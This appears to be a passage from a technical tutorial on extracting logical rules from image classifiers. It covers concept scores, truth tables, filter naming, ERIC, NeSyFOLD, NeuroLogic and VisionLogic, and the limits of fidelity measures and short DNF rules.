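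An engineer can also run f on the missing combinations. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which studies microscope images of tissue, describes a version of the method that feeds rounded concept values into the network to produce the truth table. If the engineer enters 0 for wheels and 1 for yellow panels, f will return an answer, as it does for any list of numbers. The resulting rule describes f more fully but adds little about the classifier, because f was never trained to match the classifier on such a picture. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that sample-based explanations in general leave a network's behavior outside the sampled data unknown.

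### What rounding loses near 0.5

The example assumed that f treats all pictures in a row alike. Real concept scores are graded, and f uses the grades. Take another invented network,

f = σ(4·wheels + 4·yellow panels − 5),

and compare it with the rule "wheels ∧ yellow panels":

| Wheels | Yellow panels | Rounded row | Second network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1, 1 | 0.95 (accepts) | accepts |
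| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1, 1 | 0.45 (rejects) | accepts |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.65 (accepts) | rejects |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1, 0 | 0.27 (rejects) | rejects |

The rule is right about the clear pictures but wrong about both doubtful ones. Two faint signs of a bus are not enough for f, but rounding turns them into definite ones. Conversely, a strong score for wheels can make up for a weak one for yellow panels in f, which the rule cannot express.

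Rounding also gives the table contradictory rows, since the combination 1, 0 appears once with a "yes" and once with a "no". If the program collects every combination that f accepts at least once, it includes 1, 0, and the class rule simplifies to "wheels". The validation check would normally remove this combination, because most vehicles with wheels and no yellow panels are not school buses. Feeding rounded values into f avoids the contradiction, because f(1, 0) is always 0.27, but the table then describes f only at scores of exactly 0 or 1.

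Tiny differences in score matter too much near the threshold. If the score for yellow panels rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the picture moves to a different row of the table, even though this network's output changes by at most 0.02. A rise from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing in the table. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, such as "some yellow" and "mostly yellow", when pictures that ought to be distinct end up in the same row. This adds columns and probably makes the rules longer. A decision tree can choose its own thresholds, but they may not mean much to a reader. In the digit test, one tree's rule for "even" required the score for "nine" to be below 0.0000197.

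*Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (2025) presents a method that removes the contradictions by replacing the graded function f with a "coherent" one, meaning one that is consistent with the rounding, before converting the new function's truth table into a formula. If f was not already coherent, the formula describes the replacement exactly but f only approximately.

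### Composing a rule unit by unit

So far the program has used only what goes into f and what comes out. In a ψ network it can also use the units in between. Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) make a small truth table for every unit. In their illustration, one hidden unit takes two concepts, here called p and q:

| Concepts present | Unit's output | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| both p and q | 1.0 | true |
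| only p | 0.6 | true |
| only q | 0.8 | true |
| neither | 0.0 | false |

This unit computes p ∨ q. A neighbouring unit, which takes p and a further concept r, comes out as p ∧ ¬r. The table for the output unit shows that it is true when p ∧ ¬r is true or p ∨ q is false. Substituting the formulas gives the complete rule:

(p ∧ ¬r) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q).

The truth table for a unit with two inputs has four rows, so the program can try every combination, and the rule doesn't depend on which combinations occur in the pictures. Each extra input doubles the number of rows, which is why ψ networks must be pruned so heavily.

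A long series of alternatives joined by OR is hard to follow, so the same researchers considered converting rules that cover all pictures into a series of OR conditions joined by AND. Every picture the rule accepts must then meet every condition, and a reader can check the conditions one at a time. However, the conversion can make a rule much longer. Ten alternatives with two literals each, all about different concepts, become 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 conditions.

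### A separate formula for each picture

A ReLU network reduces to a linear formula for each picture. The program writes each concept that remains after pruning with or without NOT, depending on its score in that picture. The invented ReLU network in the account of training gave σ(4·wheels + 2·yellow panels − 3) for a plain school bus. If the bus also has red paint, the second hidden unit becomes active and the formula changes to

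σ(4·wheels + 2·yellow panels − 12·red paint + 1).

Two hidden units allow up to four such formulas, and twenty allow up to about a million. To explain a class, the program again joins the local rules with OR, but now the rules may use different concepts.

A local rule of this kind can also include conditions that aren't necessary for the network's decision. The rule for the plain school bus is "wheels ∧ yellow panels", but wheels alone would give σ(1), or 0.73, which is enough for f to accept the picture.

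A program can use the weights to find which inputs are sufficient. In AIhub's *TELL* (2025), Alessio Ragno objects that rules from truth tables may not match the network, because the program derives them only after training. Ragno and colleagues designed a layer with yes-or-no inputs and only positive weights. A program looks for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than the layer's threshold. If the weights are 5, 2 and 2 and the threshold is 2.5, the first input is sufficient alone and the other two are sufficient together, so the rule is x<sub>1</sub> ∨ (x<sub>2</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub>). The same search on the formula for the plain school bus returns only "wheels", because 4 exceeds the threshold of 3 and 2 does not. For yes-or-no inputs, such a rule matches the layer exactly, even on combinations that no picture shows. But with only positive weights, the rule cannot contain "¬red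 paint" unless the designer adds the absence of red paint as a separate input.

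## Where do the concepts in the rules come from?

Every rule so far has started from a list of concept scores, such as 0.9 for wheels, but we have not yet explained how a program computes them. The concepts can come from human annotators or from units inside the classifier. An annotator who ticks "yellow belly" knows what the words mean, but the classifier may never have used the belly's colour. A unit inside the classifier does affect its answer, but whoever names the unit may get the name wrong.

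### Annotations by people

The bird rules in the earlier sections are based on CUB, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers described each photograph using a list of 312 attributes, and Ciravegna and co-workers took their concepts from that list.

Crowd workers disagree with each other and guess at parts of the bird they can't see. Researchers often clean up the answers by majority vote within a species, so that every photograph of the species gets the same attributes. The vote removes careless answers, but it can also label a bird as having a yellow belly when the photograph shows only its back. Worse, because all photographs of a species have identical concept scores, no rule can reproduce a mistake that the classifier makes on only one of them.

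New pictures also come without annotations, so a program has to detect the concepts itself before it can apply a rule to them.

### Detecting concepts in the classifier's activations

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite detect concepts from the classifier's activations, the numbers its units output for a given picture, rather than from the pixels. They run a few hundred labelled pictures through the frozen classifier and record the activations in its later layers. For each concept, they then train a small "mapping network" to predict from these activations whether the concept is present.

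The researchers tested the idea on artificial pictures of trains, with wagons of varied shapes and sizes drawn over photographic backgrounds. Three classifiers each learned to recognise one type of train from 25,000 pictures, and each was right about 99 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote an ontology, which is a set of concepts connected by logical definitions. In it, a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a train of type B is either a passenger train or a long freight train. The classifiers learned only from the type labels, not from the ontology.

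Each mapping network had either a single unit or three layers of ten, five and one units. It took about 10,500 activations as input and learned from 800 labelled pictures, with another 200 used to choose between versions. For the four best-detected relevant concepts in each classifier, the mapping networks' accuracy ranged from 93.7 to 99.5 per cent. Ordinary image networks trained to detect the same concepts directly from pixels usually did worse, especially with few labelled pictures.

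The mapping networks could generally detect a concept if it mattered to the classifier's task, and did much worse if it didn't. For example, they couldn't detect wagons with open roofs, which play no part in any of the definitions, from any of the three classifiers' activations. One exception was "long train", which the mapping network could detect from the type C classifier's activations even though it is irrelevant to type C. Most type C pictures happened to show long trains, so the classifier had apparently learned a bias in the data.

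To check what the mapping networks respond to, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also moved a grey square across 100 pictures and noted where it changed the networks' output. By their own visual judgement, these areas made sense for the concept in 94 per cent of cases. They also searched for the smallest useful set of inputs, which reduced the activations to about 5 per cent of the original number on average. For "war train", four activations were enough, and accuracy rose from 97.2 to 99.3 per cent.

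To justify a label, a reasoning program looks for a smallest set of detected concepts and definitions from which the label follows. In one example, the detectors found a long train and a freight train but no passenger train. The definitions make this a long freight train, and therefore type B. In a test on 1,000 pictures of each type, every justification relied only on correctly detected concepts for 85.5 per cent of the type A pictures, 94.2 per cent of type B and 90.6 per cent of type C.

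These percentages measure the detectors more than the explanation. People wrote the ontology that links "long freight train" to "type B", and that link would be the same for a classifier that worked in some other way. The researchers describe the justifications as plausible accounts that may differ from what the network does. In their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out that detecting information in a network's activations, as these detectors do, doesn't show that the network uses it for its answer.

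Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, removed the need for a ready-made ontology. They collect the mapping networks' outputs together with the classifier's answers, and a program searches for logical definitions that fit both. The results appear in slides by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*. The program learned this definition for type B:

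type B ↔ (freight train ∧ long train) ∨ (passenger train ∧ ¬empty train).

The learned definition matches the one the pictures are based on, except that "¬empty train" is superfluous, because a passenger train is never empty. The learned definitions agreed with the three classifiers on 99.7, 98.7 and 99.3 per cent of pictures. When the concepts described single wagons instead of whole trains, agreement fell to 94.6, 97.5 and 98.2 per cent, and the figure for type A had a spread of ten points. So the choice of concepts alone can change how faithful the rules are.

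An engineer could also feed the mapping networks' outputs into a second network of the kind described earlier. But the near-perfect scores come from a setting where people defined the classes using these same concepts. Fidelity will probably be lower on photographs, because nobody has a complete definition of, for example, a school bus in terms of its parts.

### Labels borrowed from another dataset or model

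An engineer may not have even 800 labelled pictures per concept. They can instead train the detectors on a separate collection that already has concept labels, such as Broden, or label pictures with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits a picture.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) analyses the errors that both shortcuts introduce. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the main body of a trained network, adds detectors for named concepts, and trains a new final classifier that receives only the concept scores. This classifier usually learns from true labels, so it isn't an explainer in the sense used here, but its detectors have the same weaknesses. The researchers call the detectors faithful if they predict the concepts as well as possible on images from the actual task.

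With a borrowed collection, the danger is that the same concept looks different there. A detector that learned "wheels" from close-ups of bicycles may miss the wheels of a distant bus. The researchers adapt a known bound for this situation:

error on the task's pictures ≤ error on the borrowed pictures + ½d + Ω + λ.

Here d measures how different the two collections are, Ω allows for the limited number of pictures, and λ is the combined error of the best single detector on both collections. If "wheels" means the same thing in both, λ should be negligible. An engineer can estimate d by training a program to tell which collection a picture comes from. If the program can do this accurately, the detectors may be unreliable. The formula gives only an upper limit on their error, so they may still work well when d is large.

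When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the pictures are the right ones but some labels are wrong. The number of wrong labels matters less than whether they follow a pattern. Take a detector with a single layer, whose score for activations a is π(a). With the usual losses, training ends when the average of

(π(a) − label) · a<sub>j</sub>

is zero for every activation a<sub>j</sub>. Let c\* be the correct label and c̃ the borrowed one. Both lead to the same detector if the average of

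(c̃ − c\*) · a<sub>j</sub>

is zero for every j. So the borrowed labels must either be accurate or have errors that are uncorrelated with the activations.

The vision-language model might miss yellow panels in 50 pictures and wrongly report them in 50 others. If the two groups have the same average activations, the errors cancel out and don't harm the detector. But if the model tends to report yellow panels wherever there is a traffic light, the detector will learn to treat traffic lights as evidence of yellow panels. The rule "wheels ∧ yellow panels → school bus" is then partly about traffic lights, and the reader can't tell. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together.

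A good final score doesn't rule out such errors, because even meaningless concepts can produce one. Suppose the classifier's activations depend on only two quantities, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, and someone invents two concepts by mixing them at random:

"wheels" = 0.6z<sub>1</sub> + 0.8z<sub>2</sub>

"yellow panels" = 0.8z<sub>1</sub> − 0.6z<sub>2</sub>

Neither score is related to its name, but 0.6 · "wheels" + 0.8 · "yellow panels" equals z<sub>1</sub>, and 0.8 · "wheels" − 0.6 · "yellow panels" equals z<sub>2</sub>. A network that receives the two scores can therefore recover the activations and copy the classifier perfectly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that m random scores are enough for this when the activations lie in a flat space of m dimensions. Their experiments confirm that random concepts can reach competitive accuracy.

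This matters for the second network, f, because f learns from graded scores. It could reach high fidelity by undoing the mixture instead of using the concepts as their names suggest. The written rule is less able to do this, because rounding each score to true or false discards the exact values needed to undo the mixture. If f matches the classifier closely but its rule does not, f may be using information that the concept names don't describe.

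### Turning the classifier's filters into yes-or-no concepts

The methods in the rest of this section build rules from units that the classifier already has, instead of using detectors. The surrogate is a set of rules that a rule-learning program fits to those units, rather than a second network.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns these grids into yes-or-no concepts. For each filter, it adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the grid. The filter counts as "true" for a picture if this total exceeds its average over the training pictures. A decision-tree algorithm then learns which combinations of true and false filters lead to each of the classifier's labels, and each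 path through a tree becomes a rule.

The classifier was VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. Townsend and colleagues trained it on ten sets of three types of road scene, such as desert road, forest road and street. On test pictures, the classifiers were right 81.5 to 94.7 per cent of the time and the rules 69.6 to 90.3 per cent. The rules were less accurate than the classifiers by 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points, averaging 9.5. Each rule set had 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. The program can also describe one layer's filters in terms of those in the layer before, as DeepRED did with hidden units, but with each added layer the rules became less accurate and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

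At this stage a rule contains only filter codes, as in "LW ∧ ¬SG → street". To name a filter, the researchers looked at the ten training pictures that activated it most strongly and chose a word for what they had in common. They named these two filters "crowd" and "grass", so the rule became

crowd ∧ ¬grass → street.

This is a reasonable shortcut for a classifier that only has to distinguish desert roads, forest roads and streets, though nobody would define a street this way. It accounts for at least one mistake, in which both the classifier and the rules labelled a picture of a forest road with people and no grass as a street.

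*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps this general plan but changes how the program learns rules and names filters. A filter now counts as true if its strength exceeds 0.6 times its average plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces general rules with exceptions, of the form "something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin".

To learn such a rule, FOLD-SE-M adds conditions that cover many pictures of a class and few others. If the rule still lets in pictures from other classes, the program swaps the two groups and looks for conditions that pick out the unwanted pictures. These conditions become an exception, which can have exceptions of its own. For the school bus, the result might look like this invented example:

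school bus ← yellow panels ∧ not exception 1

exception 1 ← taxi sign ∧ not window row

Under these rules, a yellow vehicle is a school bus unless it has a taxi sign and no row of windows. Two settings keep the rules general. One limits how many wrong pictures a rule may cover for each correct one, and the other sets the minimum number of pictures it must cover. A program tries the finished rules from top to bottom, so anyone reading the tenth rule must remember that the first nine didn't apply.

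Padalkar and colleagues compared their rules with ERIC's on indoor scenes and on German traffic signs. Size is the total number of conditions in the rule set:

| Classes | Classifier's accuracy | ERIC: fidelity | ERIC: accuracy | ERIC: size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity | NeSyFOLD: accuracy | NeSyFOLD: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 97% | 89% | 89% | 52 | 93% | 92% | 28 |
| 3 scenes | 94% | 82% | 81% | 118 | 85% | 84% | 49 |
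| 5 scenes | 85% | 65% | 63% | 171 | 67% | 64% | 131 |
| 10 scenes | 70% | 39% | 36% | 208 | 46% | 42% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 73% | 626 | 75% | 75% | 418 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are consistently shorter than ERIC's and slightly more faithful. The paper reports average fidelity of 78 per cent for NeSyFOLD and 70 per cent for ERIC, but NeSyFOLD's average includes two sets of road scenes for which ERIC has no fidelity figure. On the five tasks in the table, the averages are about 73 and 70 per cent. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its figures come from its own papers, which means the two programs did not explain the same trained networks.

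Neither method works well with many classes. With ten scenes, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the classifier on more than half of the pictures, so they explain little of its behaviour. That classifier was only 70 per cent accurate, but the traffic-sign classifier was 98 per cent accurate and its rules still disagreed with it on a quarter of the pictures. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to rounding filter outputs to true or false, which loses more information as the number of filters involved grows.

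They also tried a variant that produces much smaller rule sets. It first retrains the classifier for 50 epochs with Elite BackProp, a method that pushes each class to rely on only a few filters. For five scenes, the rules shrink from 131 conditions to 30, and fidelity rises from 67 to 70 per cent. For traffic signs, they shrink from 418 to 99, and fidelity rises from 75 to 85 per cent. But as with joint training, these rules explain the retrained classifier, not the original.

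### Rules for a thousand classes

ERIC and NeSyFOLD handled at most 43 classes, while ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, has 1,000. Two related systems from 2025 attempt to produce rules at this scale using only the last layer of units before the output. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

NeuroLogic, by Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, picks the 15 units that contribute most to each class, measured by weight times activation. For each unit it looks for the threshold t that maximises

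(share of the class's pictures at or above t) + (share of all other pictures below t).

A unit above its threshold counts as true. The program builds a truth table of these units from the pictures of the class and joins its rows with OR. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the rules were right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for the network, a small loss for so many classes. However, the rule for an average class has 236 alternatives, each covering 15 units, or about 3,500 literals before simplification.

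It is also unclear how well such rules work on new pictures, because the ResNet test doesn't separate the pictures that supplied the combinations from the rest. In *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, start with the same kind of rule but warn that it can fit the training pictures too closely. Their method, VisionLogic, replaces exact matching with a ranking. For each class, it lists the units that are true in the training pictures, with the most frequent first. It assigns a new picture to the class in which the picture's true units have the best average rank.

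VisionLogic also sets its thresholds differently. It first finds the class for which a unit is most representative. It then takes the correctly classified pictures of that class in which the unit contributes more than any other unit, and sets the threshold at the unit's lowest activation among them. In networks whose units can also output negative numbers, one unit can provide two concepts, one for high values and one for low values.

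The researchers tested four networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The first two are convolutional, and the other two are transformers:

| Network | Network's accuracy | VisionLogic's accuracy | Fidelity | True concepts per picture | Concepts listed per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 9 | 567 |
| ConvNet-Base | 83.8% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 34 | 825 |
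| ViT-B | 81.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% | 43 | 1,077 |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 54 | 1,227 |

Agreement on 62 to 72 per cent of pictures is impressive with 1,000 possible answers, but these figures measure the ranking, not how faithful a rule such as "beak ∧ claw → bird" would be. The explanations of whole classes are also too long to read. For Swin-T, the explanation of an average class lists 1,227 of the 1,460 available concepts.

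The ICLR 2026 version of *NEUROLOGIC* extends the approach to transformers that classify text as positive or negative. Its abstract reports no image experiments, so the evidence for NeuroLogic on photographs comes from the earlier version.

### Finding a name for a unit

People named ERIC's filters by looking at whole pictures, so the names don't show which part of a picture a filter responds to. NeSyFOLD automates the naming with segmentation masks, which are copies of pictures in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. For the ten pictures that activate a filter most, the program measures how much of the filter's highlighted area each object fills. It combines these shares into a score for each object and names the filter after the highest-scoring object, along with any others that score close to it. If the permitted gap is 0.1, a filter with scores of 0.5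 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers is named "cabinets, door".

Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by eye and counted a success if at least one of the named objects was visible in the highlighted area. A wider gap led to more successes because it produces longer names, which are easier to satisfy. But longer names also make the rules vaguer. For example, a condition that means "cabinets or a door or a drawer" is nearly always true in a kitchen and often true elsewhere.

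Overlap also can't show that the object is what activates the unit. A filter that responds to white tiles will overlap with bathtubs in most bathroom pictures. VisionLogic therefore fills a region of the picture with random noise and checks whether the unit switches from true to false. If it does, the program gradually shrinks the region to find the smallest one that still has this effect. It then keeps only that region, surrounds it with noise and checks that the unit is true again. Passing both tests is better evidence than overlap, because it shows that the region is both necessary and sufficient to activate the unit in that picture. People still have to compare the regions from many pictures, look for a common concept and choose a word for it.

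Sometimes no single word is right for a unit. Geng and colleagues found a unit in ResNet that responds to foxes' ears and also to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. If they name it "fox's ears", a rule for churches will contain fox's ears. If they name it "triangular top", the rules for foxes and churches both make sense, but a reader may expect the unit to respond to tents and pyramids, which nobody has tested. A second unit also responds to foxes' ears, so one concept can appear in a rule under two codes. Sawant and Krejčí explain that this is normal, because networks need to represent more features than they have units and so spread features across many units. A single unit can therefore respond to several unrelated things, contrary to ERIC's assumption that one word can describe each filter.

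Some units respond to whole objects. In VisionLogic's tests, no single part of a church was necessary to activate the top-ranked church unit, but covering the entire building switched the unit off. The accurate label for this unit is "church", so a rule that uses it to predict the class "church" explains nothing. Such units tend to rank highest for their class, so the most faithful rules may be the least informative.

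NeuroLogic's best-known rules show how much depends on the words:

nose ∧ ears ∧ legs → English springer

tyres ∧ truck body ∧ truck head → garbage truck

Geng and colleagues report that the first rule fits all 892 pictures of the breed and the second fits 779 of 904 garbage trucks. These counts don't include pictures of other classes. Taken literally, the first rule would label every dog, and most other mammals, an English springer. The units behind the words must be more selective, and the explanation leaves out whatever they detect about this breed. The paper also describes unit 1196 in one passage as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings, such as the road and roadside buildings, and in another as responding to the truck's body. One of these descriptions may be a slip, but the difference matters because a rule that relies on the road would expose a shortcut in the classifier, while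 one that relies on the truck's body would look sensible.

Fidelity can't reveal a wrong name, because the program calculates it from the units and never uses the words. If someone swapped "nose" and "tyres" throughout NeuroLogic's rules, fidelity would stay exactly the same. The reverse holds for annotations by people, where a reader can trust the words but needs a fidelity test to find out whether they have anything to do with the classifier. (The regions that *AtomEx* learns also need a person to name them.)

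A proper test of the names would apply the rule using only the descriptions, not the units themselves. NeuroLogic's experiment on handwritten digits comes close. It uses units in the first layer of a small network. Each unit has a weight for every pixel, so its weights form a picture, such as the upper half of a 5. Rules built from these units classified 89.4 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 97.6 per cent for the network. Geng and colleagues then replaced each unit with a simple description, which is true if enough of the image's bright pixels fall on the bright parts of the unit's picture. Accuracy fell by about six points, to 83.4 per cent, even though each description was still a template of pixels.

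## How closely can short rules match the classifier?

Engineers measure a rule's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the classifier's on images that were not used to train the second network or choose the rule.

Vidal and Ferry distinguish this kind of fidelity, which is measured on a finite set of inputs, from exact equivalence, where two models agree on every possible input. Nobody can test every possible photograph, so a fidelity figure for image rules always depends on which pictures were tested.

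### What a high percentage can hide

In the invented example with 1,000 pictures, the classifier labels 110 of them "school bus". Three rules compare with its answers as follows:

| Rule | Buses found | Buses missed | False alarms | Fidelity | Balanced fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels ∧ yellow panels | 105 | 5 | 5 | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| wheels ∧ yellow panels ∧ window row | 90 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 90.9% |
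| never a school bus | 0 | 110 | 0 | 89.0% | 50.0% |

The last rule explains nothing, yet it agrees with the classifier on 89 per cent of the pictures because 89 per cent of them aren't buses. This base rate, rather than zero, is the right baseline for the other scores. For one of 200 equally common bird species, the rule "never" would score 99.5 per cent.

Balanced fidelity removes this advantage. It averages the rule's agreement on the pictures the classifier accepts and on those it rejects, so for the first rule it is

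½ (105/110 + 885/890) = 97.4 per cent.

A rule that always gives the same answer has a balanced score of 50 per cent. The two serious rules differ clearly on this score but only slightly in plain fidelity, because the stricter one misses 20 of the 110 buses. However, the stricter rule has no false alarms, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a sufficient condition.

Balanced fidelity can mislead too, especially when a class is rare. Suppose a classifier accepts 50 of 50,000 pictures, and a rule accepts all 50 along with 2 per cent of the others. Its balanced fidelity is 99 per cent. But that 2 per cent is 999 pictures, so the classifier rejects about 95 per cent of the pictures the rule accepts. Chance also matters more with so few accepted pictures, because the rule's decision on each of the 50 changes the score by one percentage point.

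Pictures that are easy to reject raise both scores. Of the 1,000 pictures in the example, 780 show neither yellow panels nor a row of windows, and any sensible rule rejects them. Without them, "wheels ∧ yellow panels" has a balanced fidelity of 95.5 per cent instead of 97.4. The drop can be much larger with real photographs. Tredowicz and colleagues fitted scorecards for twenty random classes, and these fell from 98.4 to 80.3 per cent when the rejected pictures came from the five most similar classes.

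Rules can also match a classifier well on average but poorly on its mistakes, which are often the reason for wanting an explanation. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, tested this on tabular data. On a dataset that rates cars as acceptable or not, a decision tree trained on a small network's answers agreed with the network on 95.1 per cent of test cases, but on only 38.5 per cent of the cases the network got wrong. The network was right 96.2 per cent of the time, so its mistakes barely affected the average. The percentages fit a test with 13 mistakes, of which the tree reproduced five, so the exact figure for mistakes means little. An engineer who wants to find faults in a classifier should report fidelity on its mistakes separately.

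All these examples concern yes-or-no decisions. With 1,000 equally common classes, always choosing the same class agrees with the classifier on only 0.1 per cent of pictures. VisionLogic's 62 to 72 per cent is therefore a better result than a direct comparison with the 89 per cent for "never a school bus" suggests.

### Two places where agreement can fail

A rule taken from a second network can differ from the classifier because the second network, f, failed to imitate it, or because the written rule failed to reproduce f. Let D(a, b) be the share of pictures on which a and b give different answers. Then

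D(rule, classifier) ≤ D(f, classifier) + D(rule, f).

To see why, take any picture on which the rule and the classifier disagree. Since f cannot agree with both, it must disagree with at least one of them, so the picture counts at least once on the right-hand side.

The second network accepts all 110 pictures with wheels and yellow panels, and it disagrees with the classifier on 10 of the 1,000 pictures, or 1 per cent. The stricter school bus rule rejects the 20 of those 110 that have no row of windows, so it disagrees with the second network on 2 per cent. Adding the two figures gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the rule's disagreement with the classifier. The actual disagreement is 2 per cent, because the rule correctly rejects five pictures that the second network wrongly accepts.

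Because the answers are yes or no, the rule agrees with the classifier on any picture where f disagrees with both. The rate at which the rule disagrees with the classifier therefore lies between the difference and the sum of the other two disagreement rates. If f matches the classifier on 95 per cent of pictures and the rule matches f on 95 per cent, the rule's fidelity to the classifier can be anything from 90 to 100 per cent. The same bound holds for balanced fidelity if all three comparisons use the same two groups of pictures, those the classifier accepts and those it rejects.

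By measuring the gaps separately, an engineer can see what to fix. If f doesn't match the classifier, f may need more concepts or more training. If f matches well but the rule doesn't, the mismatch comes from rounding the scores, dropping rare combinations or leaving out weak concepts, and a longer rule or different thresholds may help.

### The 2021 benchmark

In 2021, Ciravegna and colleagues compared their three network designs with two kinds of model that people can read directly, a decision tree with at most five levels and a Bayesian rule list. A statistical program chooses the if-then rules in a Bayesian rule list, and a reader tries them in order. The researchers repeated each experiment on ten different splits of the data, or five for the bird data, and tested the rules on examples outside the training set. They measured length by writing each rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF)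 and counting its terms.

Each cell gives the rule's average fidelity, followed by its average length:

| Task | ψ network | μ network | ReLU network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of hospital patients | 51.6%, 20.6 | 88.4%, 15.8 | 75.6%, 39.5 | 100%, 66.6 | 100%, 57.7 |
| Electoral democracies | 69.7%, 5.4 | 94.7%, 9.1 | 96.4%, 18.4 | 100%, 30.2 | 100%, 145.7 |
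| Even and odd digits | 65.7%, 96.9 | 99.8%, 80.5 | 99.9%, 73.3 | 100%, 47.5 | 100%, 1,352.3 |
| Bird species | 77.3%, 16.0 | 95.2%, 14.7 | 89.3%, 60.6 | 100%, 45.9 | 100%, 8.9 |
| Hospital patients, imitating a separate classifier | 55.7%, 24.3 | 88.4%, 15.8 | 74.1%, 61.3 | 100%, 66.6 | 100%, 40.5 |

In the first four tasks, the models learned from true labels, and fidelity measures only how closely each written rule matches f, the model it came from. The 95.2 per cent for birds, for example, compares the μ network's rules with the μ network, not with a separate image classifier. Trees and rule lists score 100 per cent automatically because they are already rules. They are limited in what they can learn, though, and on birds the decision tree was 81.6 per cent accurate, compared with 92.2 per cent for the μ network.

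The ψ network was accurate, but its rules lost much of what it had learned. It classified 99.8 per cent of digits correctly as even or odd, yet its rules matched its output on only 65.7 per cent. Its rule for democracies was the shortest in the table, at 5.4 terms, but differed from the network's output in nearly a third of cases. The μ network did best overall of the three designs. Its rules were shorter than the ReLU network's in four of the five tasks, and they were also more faithful on birds and hospital patients.

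No method produced the shortest rules on every task. On birds, the Bayesian rule list produced shorter and more accurate rules than the μ network (96.0 against 93.7 per cent), but it took more than a day to compute. On digits, it produced over 1,300 terms for a distinction that people can state with five digits.

Only the last row, on hospital records, involves a separate classifier. The μ network's rules there have a fidelity of 88.4 per cent and an average length of 15.8. Ciravegna and colleagues define fidelity in this task as agreement with the separate classifier, but their other figures don't fit that definition. They report that the decision tree imitated the classifier with 77.5 per cent accuracy, so a rule identical to the tree can't agree with the classifier on every case. The row probably compares each rule with the model it came from, as the rows above it do. The μ network's fidelity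 and length, including the spread between runs, are also identical in both hospital tasks, which may be a copying error.

The μ network matched the classifier on 79.4 per cent of patients, a gap of 20.6 points. If 88.4 per cent is the agreement between the rule and the μ network, the gap between them is 11.6 points. The two-gap bound then puts the rule's fidelity to the classifier between about 68 and 91 per cent.

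### Decisions that have no short rule in this form

Sometimes a rule is long because the decision itself is awkward to write as alternatives joined by OR. Suppose a classifier accepts a picture whenever at least five of ten concepts are present. The DNF needs one alternative for each way of choosing five concepts from ten:

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 alternatives, with 5 × 252 = 1,260 literals.

This rule cannot be written with fewer alternatives. If a picture has exactly five of the concepts, some alternative must accept it. That alternative has to require all five, because otherwise it would also accept a picture with only four. Each group of five therefore needs its own alternative.

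A scorecard expresses the same decision in one line by giving each concept one point and requiring at least five. A neural network adds up weighted evidence in much the same way, so decisions of this type are natural for it to learn. The m-of-n questions in TREPAN's trees avoid the same problem.

Parity is even harder to match with a short rule. If the classifier accepts pictures with an odd number of the ten concepts, adding or removing any one concept reverses its decision. Each alternative in the rule must therefore specify whether each of the ten concepts is present, so it covers only one combination. Half of the 2<sup>10</sup> combinations contain an odd number of concepts, so the rule has 512 alternatives and 5,120 literals.

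Scorecards can't express parity even for two concepts. To accept wheels alone and yellow panels alone, a scorecard must give each concept at least the threshold, T. A picture with neither concept scores zero and must fail, so T has to be above zero. A picture with both concepts scores at least 2T, so it passes when it should fail. An ordinary image class is unlikely to resemble parity, but it could plausibly depend on counting evidence, so a long DNF may simply mean that a scorecard would suit the classifier better.

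*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* measures this cost on real image networks. In its search for m-of-n rules, the program minimises

error + β × complexity,

where the complexity depends on the logarithm of the rule's length in DNF, and β sets how much error the researcher will accept for a shorter rule. For one unit in a network that recognises pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was of the type "5 of 13", which has 1,287 alternatives in DNF. A small penalty on complexity shortened it to "3 of 4", with only four alternatives, and increased the error by about 70 per cent. A heavy penalty left a single input and about five times the original error.

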